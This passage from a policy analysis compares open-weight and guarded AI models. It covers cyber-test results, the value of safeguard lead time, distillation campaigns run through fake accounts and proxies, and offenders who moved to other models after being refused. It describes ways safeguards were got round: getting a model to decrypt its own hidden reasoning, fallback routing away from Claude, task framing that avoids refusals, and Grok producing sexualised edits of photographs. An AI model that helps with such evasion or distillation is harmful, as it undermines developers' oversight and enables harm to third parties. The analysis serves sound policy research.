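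Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro had closed much of this gap. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares Kimi with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
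|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus and other basic protections; the attacker starts inside | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, reaching step 20 of 23 on average | Finished 2 of 10, reaching step 19 on average |
| A harder version with patched machines; the attacker starts outside, with one vulnerable website to aim at | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none, reaching step 21 of 23 at best |
| A network with no planted route in and no known weaknesses | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

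With so few attempts, the small differences between the two models could easily be due to chance. AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, although it refuses nearly every direct harmful request, so its refusals evidently depend a great deal on how a task is presented.

The newest closed models were still well ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the third network in every run they completed. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

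Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag stayed within July's range even though closed models had made unusually large jumps in between. The lead time is slightly longer than the lag, because nobody outside Moonshot could alter the new model until the company published its weights in November. It is longer still if counted from Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, because the research group Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on that model. By that count, guarded models had almost this level of ability for about seven months before an open-weight model did.

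### A rough comparison for biology

AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. The gpt-oss study allows a rough estimate of the lag in biology. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. It did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the lag was probably somewhat longer.

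This is only one comparison, and it is unusual because OpenAI built both models and had the expertise to bring out nearly everything gpt-oss could do. Less skilled offenders would have got less from it, and a developer without a leading closed model might have taken longer to produce such a model. The study also predates the large gains of 2026. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that open-weight models trail by years in biology but only by months in hacking.

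### From test scores to real harm

AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than well-run real ones. Nobody is defending them, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers planted a route for the attacker to find in all but one of the networks, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 succeeded in attacking that one. The three newer networks also leave out cloud services, which many companies rely on. AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in.

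Poorly defended companies are common, though, and an attacker doesn't need to break into any particular one. Each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, a success rate of three in ten means spending about $140 per breached network, which is little compared with what a ransom could bring in.

An offender with a capable model also has to choose a victim, turn access into money and avoid arrest. Running a private copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 is expensive, too. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many offenders would have to rent hardware or use a hosting company, which might monitor them.

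Sceptics cited by Epoch AI argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair warning against inferring harm directly from test scores. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model with safeguards, so the lack of a catastrophe could mean either that the ability is less dangerous than it looks or that the safeguards worked. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights is a better test of the sceptics' view, but one month after the release is too soon to judge the result.

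### What a lead of several months is worth

If open-weight models keep catching up with closed models within months, safeguards on closed models mainly delay misuse. Their value is the harm they prevent during that delay, plus any later harm that people prevent by using the delay to build defences.

Suppose a new closed model can be used to break into hospitals through a weakness that 1,000 of them share. Offenders with an unguarded copy of the model would attack 100 hospitals a month, but the closed model's safeguards limit them to 10. Defenders can fix the weakness at 100 hospitals a month. A hospital also fixes it after an attack, so none is attacked twice. An equally capable open-weight model appears five months after the closed one.

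| | Attacked in the first five months | Attacked later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead time: offenders have an unguarded model from the start | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Five months' lead, and defenders start at once | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| Five months' lead, but defenders wait for the open-weight model | 50 | 475 | 525 |

With no lead time, offenders and defenders each reach 100 hospitals a month, and no vulnerable hospitals remain after five months. With a five-month lead and defenders making repairs during that time, 550 hospitals are no longer vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives, and the two sides split the remaining 450. The safeguards prevent 450 attacks during the lead time, but half of these happen later, so the lasting reduction is 225 attacks. If the defenders wait, the total number of attacks is slightly higher than with no lead time, because a few hospitals are attacked before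 repairs begin.

As long as the defenders start at once and the lead time, T months, is no longer than about nine months, the number of hospitals attacked is

10T + (1,000 − 110T) ÷ 2 = 500 − 45T

so each month of lead time spares 45 hospitals. A lead of seven months would leave 185 victims and a lead of four months would leave 320. In this example, the difference between the two ends of AISI's range is thus 135 hospitals.

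The formula can also be used to compare ways to reduce the harm. With five months' lead, the total is 275 victims. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would lower it to 250, and a sixth month of lead would lower it to 230. Fixing 150 hospitals a month instead of 100 would lower it to 130. Other numbers would give other results, but when safeguards already stop nine in ten offenders, perfecting them can easily prevent less harm than speeding up repairs.

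When harms recur instead of using up their targets, a lead has value even if nobody uses the time to improve defences. If a model enables 100 frauds a month without safeguards and 10 with them, a five-month lead prevents 450 frauds rather than postponing them.

Defenders benefit from the lead time only if they can use the guarded model or learn what it has found. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview alongside an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. By contrast, the leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff during a break-in. Safeguards that block defenders as well as attackers move the hospital example towards its last row.

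The same lead would probably help less in biology. A software company can often issue a fix within weeks, while developing and stockpiling a vaccine or improving the ventilation in public buildings takes years. A lead of four to seven months would mostly shorten the period in which an attack could happen. If a model without safeguards raised the chance of a mass-casualty attack by 0.1 percentage points a month, a five-month delay would avoid about half a percentage point of risk. That reduction is well worth having when an attack could kill millions of people, but most of the defences would still be missing when the lead ended.

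The hospital formula can also estimate the harm from a single open-weight release. If the next equally capable open-weight model would have appeared two months later, publishing the first one leads to 90 more hospitals being hacked. Better refusal training in that model would prevent few of these attacks, since offenders can remove it. Filtering its training data could prevent all 90, but only if it left the model unable to hack hospitals. After Moonshot's filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro could still exploit four out of five of the flaws it was tested on.

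## What has been observed: copying between companies and misuse by offenders

In the chemistry experiments described earlier, training an open-weight model on a few thousand harmless answers from a guarded model gave it much of the guarded model's knowledge. In 2026, American companies and government agencies accused Chinese AI developers of collecting millions of such answers. If open-weight models are catching up through this kind of training, called distillation, it is shortening the lead time that gives closed models' safeguards much of their value. Companies also published accounts of criminals, propagandists and spies misusing their models, which give some idea of how often offenders refused by one model turn to another.

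### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies got around this restriction and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

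The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using software tools. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a student model more to learn from than the answer alone. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

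The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access through networks of fake accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request looked like ordinary work, and Anthropic recognised the campaigns only because coordinated accounts sent variations on the same prompt tens of thousands of times.

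The numbers grew quickly. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them, from which the daily averages are calculated.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
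| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures count exchanges, not training examples. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same to some customers who used its models through outside coding tools. Anyone who tests a model through its developer's service, instead of running downloaded weights, therefore has to consider which model is answering.

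The other two companies relied on middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts that resellers had recorded, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

OpenAI described a smaller but more ingenious campaign on September 30. The company hides its models' step-by-step reasoning, partly because competitors could train on it, and returns it to users only in encrypted form. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators never broke the encryption. They copied the encrypted text into a new conversation and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down.

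Sixteen thousand prompts from 4,000 users is an average of four each, far too few for any one account to stand out. The total is still more than enough to matter, since Kaunismaa and colleagues needed only about 1,000 examples for a significant gain in one branch of chemistry. A campaign aimed at a single dangerous subject could therefore be so much smaller than Alibaba's that it goes unnoticed.

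### How good the evidence of responsibility is

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests. Some of this data led to particular DeepSeek researchers, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. This is the right kind of evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic published only descriptions of the records.

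OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and said it couldn't tell whether the rest was related. CyberScoop found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's statement, and OpenAI declined to provide any, citing security. Anthropic's September report gives the attribution some support because it describes Moonshot using nearly the same trick on Claude that summer. But the report also describes DeepSeek using the trick, so the method alone isn't enough to identify Moonshot.

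Shared proxy networks make mistakes more likely. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool, and some of the accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The American government had made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, three of its agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added detail in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also made claims about specific models, for example that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from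 Claude Fable 5.

Some of those details are questionable. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the dates as given can't be right. The advisory also counts gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the general accusation, which Anthropic's counts support independently, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for the history of any one model.

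### China's reply, and what Chinese documents show

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless. The ministry said that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and that calling it an attack only when Chinese companies do it is a double standard. It had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence.

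Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, and says leading developers routinely use it on their own models. It objects to the fake accounts, stolen payment cards and breached terms of service, which the ministry's reply, as Chen and Li report it, doesn't address. An American start-up that trains on a Chinese open-weight model, under a licence that allows it, hasn't done the same thing. The charge of a double standard has more force when applied to how American companies trained their own models. Google and OpenAI both used a great deal of other people's writing without asking. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, which reports a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Google's Gemini, treats it as ironic that these two companies should complain of data theft.

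Reuters journalists gathered evidence independently of the accusers by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

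The documents show that distillation from American models is widespread and that Chinese researchers describe it openly, but they don't confirm the covert campaigns. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper but don't tell companies to distil American models. According to an American official, Chinese regulators told their American counterparts in July that they were open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

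A dangerous ability does the same damage whether or not it was copied with permission, though the fairness of the copying matters for trade policy and for the legal measures against it.

### How much of the narrowing gap distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. The three American agencies go further than the official and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

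All of these people have interests at stake. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and argued in its February announcement that China's rapid progress makes the restrictions seem ineffective only because people don't see the distillation behind it. Chinese developers would prefer that their progress be credited to their own work.

The size of the campaigns doesn't show how much the copying helped either. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account are fewer than the 800,000 samples it took from its own R1 to train the small copies, so those exchanges probably don't explain much of DeepSeek's progress. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and DeepSeek may also have copied from other companies. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could plausibly have made a large difference. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the reasoning it collected to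 help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but nobody outside Alibaba knows how good those models would have been without it.

If The Decoder was right that Claude's filters limited Kimi K3's hacking ability, filters on a closed model also slow down the companies that copy it. But Kimi K3.1 Pro soon caught up with Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos 5 to the general public and has seen no attempt to distil it, so the improvement more likely came from Moonshot's extra reinforcement learning than from copying Mythos 5's answers.

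This doesn't rule out a large indirect contribution. Anthropic reports from its own research that a student model that learns general reasoning from a stronger model can also become more dangerous in biology or hacking, even when the stronger model's answers contain little about either. Moonshot's reinforcement learning may have worked so well because it started from reasoning copied from another model.

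The evidence therefore suggests that distillation is an important cause of the narrowing gap, but doesn't show that it is the main one. No company has described the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train the same model twice with the same computing power, once with the American models' answers and once without, and measure how many months of progress separate the two.

According to Axios, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios thinks the abilities of distilled models may become less valuable as American companies get better at detecting the copying. Better detection could hold back a copying company's next model, but it can't remove abilities from a model whose weights are already public.

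### Whether safeguards come with the copied abilities

Anthropic said in February that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". It published no measurements to support either statement. Laboratory results on distillation support the more cautious February statement, since student models often refused less after distillation, even when trained on harmless answers.

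However, a company can train refusals into the student model afterwards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has its own refusals. They are easy to bypass or remove, but that could be just as true if Moonshot had never sent a prompt to Claude. With distillation, the student model first learns the ability from the teacher's answers, and it gets safeguards only if the copying company then adds them.

When Z.AI was preparing its GLM-5.3 model, another developer's weaker safeguards undid part of the benefit of Claude Fable's. According to Anthropic's September report, Z.AI's researchers turned public data on software flaws into hacking puzzles and tried to collect solutions from Fable. Fable's safeguards degraded the results so much that the researchers gave up on it. They switched to two models they judged to be less well guarded, collecting solutions from another American company's leading model and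 using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

This is the closest thing on record to the weakest-link rule operating between closed models, but the account comes from the company whose safeguards held, and nobody has shown how much GLM-5.3 gained. One of the two weaker models was also Anthropic's own, so an older model that a developer still sells can undermine strong safeguards on its newest one.

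### Offenders who went elsewhere

The two companies' misuse reports contain a few clear cases of people who were refused by one model and turned to another. In one, an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider operation had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines, so the refusal was only a small inconvenience.

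Another case involved a platform that gave life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve covert access to American models. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists were building a weapon, and similar work can lead to vaccines, but according to the application, the work was based at a military research institute. The platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

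Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator returned within days and then made the platform send biology questions directly to more permissive models. The operator also wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Once such software exists, its users can switch models without any effort and may not know they have done so.

A third researcher, working on how bird flu adapts to mammals, kept using Anthropic's models but exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its least capable and least guarded class. Anthropic thinks that he used them because of the filters on its better models, and that he got mostly clerical help. If so, the safeguards worked even though he never stopped using AI, because an offender who switches to a worse alternative gets less help.

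### Offenders who stayed

Most of the cases in these reports suggest the opposite. Anthropic found Russian spies, Chinese-speaking hackers and criminal gangs using Claude for months, and some went to great lengths to keep using it. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties ran his campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and identify which customer to bill. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked some thirty AI companies in about four days in a failed attempt to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet.

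Demand for Claude is strong enough that fraudsters exploit it. One group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' real Claude credentials to sell to others.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons against American data centres and tariffs. They did this even though OpenAI bans access from China and capable Chinese models were free to download. The model refused when they asked for abuse aimed at a dissident. OpenAI notes the irony of their choice and says it can't tell why they made it.

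The simplest of several plausible reasons is that guarded models do most of what offenders want. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that a meaningful share of the activity consisted of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. The operators of a scam that posed as law firms used ChatGPT mostly for translation, which doesn't require a model without refusals.

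Another factor is quality. A better model helps an intruder who needs to understand an unfamiliar network more than it helps a scammer who needs a letter written. Stolen keys also remove the usual drawbacks of a commercial service, because the victim pays the bill and the activity appears under the victim's name. Running a large open-weight model privately means renting or buying hardware, so the guarded model may be cheaper for a thief.

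Refusals can also be too narrow to make a user leave. A Russian operator producing propaganda in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, which may have spared those people serious harm, but he switched to claims from anonymous sources and kept using Claude.

Offenders who use several models have not necessarily switched because one refused. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to hold conversations as more than 4,700 invented people, a small model from another company to suggest replies for hired workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. They chose each model for what it did well. Claude almost never refused, because no single conversation revealed the fraud.

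Abusive imagery shows how much convenience matters to less determined people. For years, people had been able to make fake nude pictures of real people using image models that anyone could download and alter. But around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, its built-in chatbot, would edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and they produced such pictures in huge numbers. xAI, Grok's developer, first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers and then said that it had blocked such edits of real people.

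Making these pictures with open models takes more effort, and most of the people who made them with Grok had evidently not gone to that trouble. In the terms used at the start, much of the harm was therefore direct harm from a closed model with weak safeguards, not lost protection elsewhere. Safeguards on a popular service can thus prevent a great deal of casual abuse, even when a determined person can get the same result from a downloaded model.

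### What the reports can't show

A company sees only its own service. Suppose that 1,000 people want AI help with a crime, and that 600 use downloaded models from the start while 400 try a guarded service. After a few refusals, 300 of the 400 leave without attracting attention, and the other 100 persist until the company bans them. The company will report 100 offenders, all of whom stuck with the guarded model, even though three quarters of those who tried it had left and nine tenths of all the offenders were using something else.

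The real cases have the same bias. OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign against Japan's prime minister had gone ahead if the user had not come back to have his reports edited. Anthropic learned how the biology platform avoided Claude because Claude wrote much of the code. Offenders who leave and don't return are missing from both companies' records. Anthropic also says it chose its cases for being notable and new, not typical, so the share of them that involved a switch can't be used to estimate how often offenders switch.

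Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. That could be because the safeguards worked, because offenders expected them to work and didn't try, or because misuse went undetected. These explanations imply very different levels of protection from strong safeguards.

### What a better study would measure

The useful quantity is the share of harm that a refusal really prevents:

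share prevented = 1 − d × r

Here d is the share of refused offenders who go to another model, and r is the harm they then do as a fraction of what they would have done with the first model. If 60% move and do half as much harm with the replacement, the refusal prevents 70% of the harm. If all of them move and do just as much harm, it prevents none. The misuse reports show that d is above zero but contain very little information about r.

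When police seize a suspect's computer, they could record which AI models he used, whether he had downloaded any, which requests the models refused and what he did next. These records would leave out offenders who are never caught, but they wouldn't depend on which company's service an offender had used. Companies that host open-weight models could supply some of the missing data, since many offenders can't run a large model at home.

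Sudden changes in safeguards also give researchers a chance to estimate d. When xAI restricted Grok's image editing, researchers could have compared reports from victims before and after, and checked whether use of other image tools rose over the same weeks. If total reports fell and use of other tools rose little, that would mean a low d. Researchers could make the same comparison whenever a company tightens its filters on hacking, if its competitors recorded similar requests in the same way.

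Download counts for models with their refusals removed are easier to get but harder to interpret. People also download such models to write fiction, to do research or out of curiosity, and one copy can serve a whole gang. The model names that services advertise are unreliable too, as the case of the false Claude reseller shows. A researcher would learn less about r from download counts than from buying access to the AI services advertised to criminals and working out which model each one actually uses.

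## What cybersecurity shows about one party's weakness harming others

Nobody has measured how much harm an AI model's refusals prevent when offenders can go elsewhere. Researchers have measured similar effects in computer security, where criminals use one person's unprotected computer to attack others, and in car theft, where one driver's anti-theft device changes the risk to other people's cars.

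### Herd protection and the decision to patch

A patch is an update that closes a flaw in a program. It protects the computer that receives it, and it also protects other computers, because a machine that a worm can't infect can't pass the worm on. Suppose that, if nobody had the patch, each infected machine would infect four others before its owner cleaned it. Once three quarters of machines have the patch, each infected machine infects only one other on average. Above that share, the worm dies out. If R is the number of machines that each infected one would infect without any patches, a worm shrinks when the share of patched machines exceeds

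1 − 1/R

The owners of the remaining machines are then fairly safe although they did nothing. This is herd protection, and vaccines work the same way.

Failing to patch a computer can harm people whose own computers are clean. Criminals join infected machines into botnets, networks they control remotely, and use them to send spam, host fraudulent websites or flood a victim's site with traffic. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) cites estimates that about 5% of all computers on the internet were infected at the time. Many of the owners didn't know, and an owner who notices nothing wrong has little reason to fix the computer.

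*Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) models how users decide whether to patch their software. Patching takes time or money, and each user who skips it raises the risk for others. In an early version of the model, Tunca (2004) found that some users patch while others run the software unpatched, and that forcing everyone to patch doesn't help.

In a simplified example, patching a machine costs $90. An infection would cost users between $0 and $1,000, spread evenly across that range, and an unpatched machine's chance of infection equals the share of machines that are unpatched. Without intervention, the 30% of users who would lose less than $300 don't patch. For a user who would lose exactly $300, a 30% chance of infection means an expected loss of $90, which equals the cost of the patch.

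| Policy | Unpatched machines | Average cost per user, including infections |
|---|---|---|
| Users decide for themselves | 30% | $76.50 |
| $30 rebate for patching | 24.5% | $75.30 |
| Everyone must patch | 0% | $90.00 |

The rebate doesn't count as a cost because it only transfers money. Mandatory patching does worst because it forces people with almost nothing to lose to spend $90. August and Tunca also considered a tax on using the software. For software that a company sells, they found that a rebate is best for both society and the seller when risk and patching costs are both high.

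In this example, all the losses fall on the software's users. If each infected machine also did more than $150 of harm to outsiders, mandatory patching would be better than letting users choose, though a larger rebate would be better still. Most victims of AI misuse are outsiders, so a policy that looks wasteful to a developer and its customers may still be worthwhile.

### Where the infected machines were

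Home users are too numerous to persuade one by one. Governments therefore turned to internet service providers (ISPs), which can warn customers whose computers are infected or disconnect those computers. This could work only if a manageable number of ISPs served most of the infected machines. The world had between 4,000 and 100,000 ISPs, depending on the definition.

Van Eeten and colleagues studied this with a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used. Between 2005 and 2008, the trap logged 63 billion messages and connection attempts from about 138 million internet addresses. Botnets sent 80% to 90% of all spam in those years, so each address probably represented at least one infected machine.

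Ten ISPs accounted for about 30% of these addresses worldwide, and 50 accounted for more than half. The next 150 added only 8 percentage points. One machine can appear under several addresses and several machines can share one, but the pattern was the same for daily averages and for spam volume.

The largest ISPs had more infected customers, but size explained only part of the difference. Among ISPs of similar size, the number of infected machines typically varied a hundredfold, and more than tenfold even within the United States or Germany. Thirty-four ISPs were among the 50 with the most infected machines in all four years. An ISP's management evidently had considerable freedom to do better or worse under the same laws and market conditions.

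Many ISPs could have done more. One with over four million customers contacted roughly 1,000 of them a month about infections. Even if only 1% of its customers had infected machines, that would have been over 40,000 people.

Concentration made the problem more manageable because criminals took over home computers wherever they found them, so the harm from different ISPs added up. Van Eeten and colleagues warn that other crimes work differently. A criminal who wants to rent a server can look for a "bulletproof" hosting company, one that ignores complaints about its customers. If he can find one, better behaviour by the other hosts won't stop him.

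### The slow clean-up of Conficker

Knowing where infected machines are doesn't ensure that anybody cleans them. Conficker, a worm discovered in November 2008, is an unusually clear test of this. It entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Early that year, a group of companies and researchers blocked or took over the internet domains through which the worm received instructions. The criminals lost control of most of the botnet and eventually abandoned it. The infected machines kept trying to contact the criminals but reached the defenders' servers instead.

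Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used more than five years of records from those servers to compare 62 countries. In each country, the number of infected machines rose to a peak, typically around the end of 2010, and then declined roughly as

infected machines = H × e^(−γt)

where H is the number at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then and γ is the rate of clean-up. The median γ was 0.009, which means that the number fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a tenth of the machines are still infected after five years. Nearly a million remained infected worldwide when the study appeared.

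Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national anti-botnet centres, which typically collected data on infections, told ISPs which customers to contact and offered help with removal. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with a centre cleaned up faster. If the centres had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.54). Only a handful of countries had centres, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened.

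ISPs may have ignored Conficker because it seemed harmless once the criminals had gone, but machines that still have it are open to other attacks. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. Comparing the records day by day reduced the overlap to 6%, which is still large for two infections that each affected a small percentage of users.

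Differences in technological development and software piracy mattered more than national anti-botnet centres. Together they explained 78% of the variation in how badly Conficker hit different countries, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable the software. Two North American ISPs told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend automatic updates and clean-up tools that need no action from the user, and think that pirated copies should receive them too.

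Other botnets have also proved persistent. A significant part of Mozi, which lost its controllers in 2023, was still active nearly two years later.

### Forged addresses: one network pays and others benefit

The owner of an infected computer runs some risk, but a network that lets its users forge their internet addresses usually doesn't, because the resulting attacks hit somebody else.

Every packet on the internet carries the address of its supposed sender. An attacker can forge a victim's address and send small requests to servers that give long replies, which then flood the victim. The attacker's network could prevent this by checking that outgoing packets carry addresses that belong to it. Internet engineers have recommended this check since about 2000. The check costs the network money but doesn't protect it from forged packets sent by other networks.

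Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, measured how many networks do the check. Volunteers installed a program that tried to send forged packets to the researchers' servers. In the year to August 2019, forged packets got out of at least part of 25% of the networks tested. The share was 30.5% when the researchers excluded computers behind home routers, which block many forged packets by accident. In a week of similar tests in May 2006, it was 20.4%. The volunteers weren't a random sample, but the results showed no sign that the check had become more common in 13 years.

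The researchers also examined four attempts to persuade organisations to adopt it.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,877 private emails to operators of failing networks | No visible effect, and repairs didn't slow down after the emails stopped |
| Monthly public lists of failing and repaired networks, sent to operators' mailing lists | Repairs rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month |
| An industry pledge to follow good practice | 25% of members' networks failed, compared with 22% of all networks in similar tests |
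| Wording in American research grants that encouraged the check | 3 of 22 funded institutions failed, compared with none of 10 others |

Publicity worked best, although this wasn't a controlled experiment. In Brazil, the share of failing networks that made repairs rose from 21% in the year before the lists began to 31% in the year after, though a training programme for operators may have helped. In the United States, the share rose from 16% to 24%. But for every block of addresses that an operator had repaired, about 13 showed no sign of repair.

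Members of the industry pledge seem to have done better on tests they ran themselves. The pledge asked new members to submit a test of their own network, and in tests that looked like these, only 11% failed. The 25% figure comes from tests behind a home router or similar device, which were more likely to come from visitors. A company may therefore meet a standard where it expects an inspection and miss it elsewhere, and the same could be true of an AI developer that runs its own safety tests.

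Cost alone can't explain why so many networks skip the check, because many also skip a similar one that benefits them directly. Filtering incoming packets stops outsiders from pretending to be inside the network, yet 67% of the tested networks lacked this filter in at least one place. Operators often lack the time or knowledge to maintain filters, and some believed they had turned the check on everywhere until a test showed otherwise. Luckie and colleagues argue that equipment makers should switch it on by default, since operators would then have to make an effort to turn it off.

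### Hidden trackers and visible protection

The clearest estimate of how one person's protection affects others comes from LoJack, the hidden car tracker that Kunreuther and Heal contrasted with alarm signs. After a theft, police remotely activate its radio transmitter and follow the signal. Because thieves can't tell which cars have one, any fall in thefts after LoJack arrives in a city benefits all car owners.

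In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) found that car theft fell sharply in American cities after the introduction of LoJack, a hidden car-tracking device, while other crimes barely changed. In central cities, every three LoJacks prevented about one theft a year, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), NBER's summary of their working paper. LoJack owners and their insurers gained from recovering stolen cars sooner and in better condition, but this was less than a tenth of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, an additional device produced benefits worth up to 15 times its cost. Insurance discounts were much too small to compensate buyers for the benefit to others, so too few people bought one.

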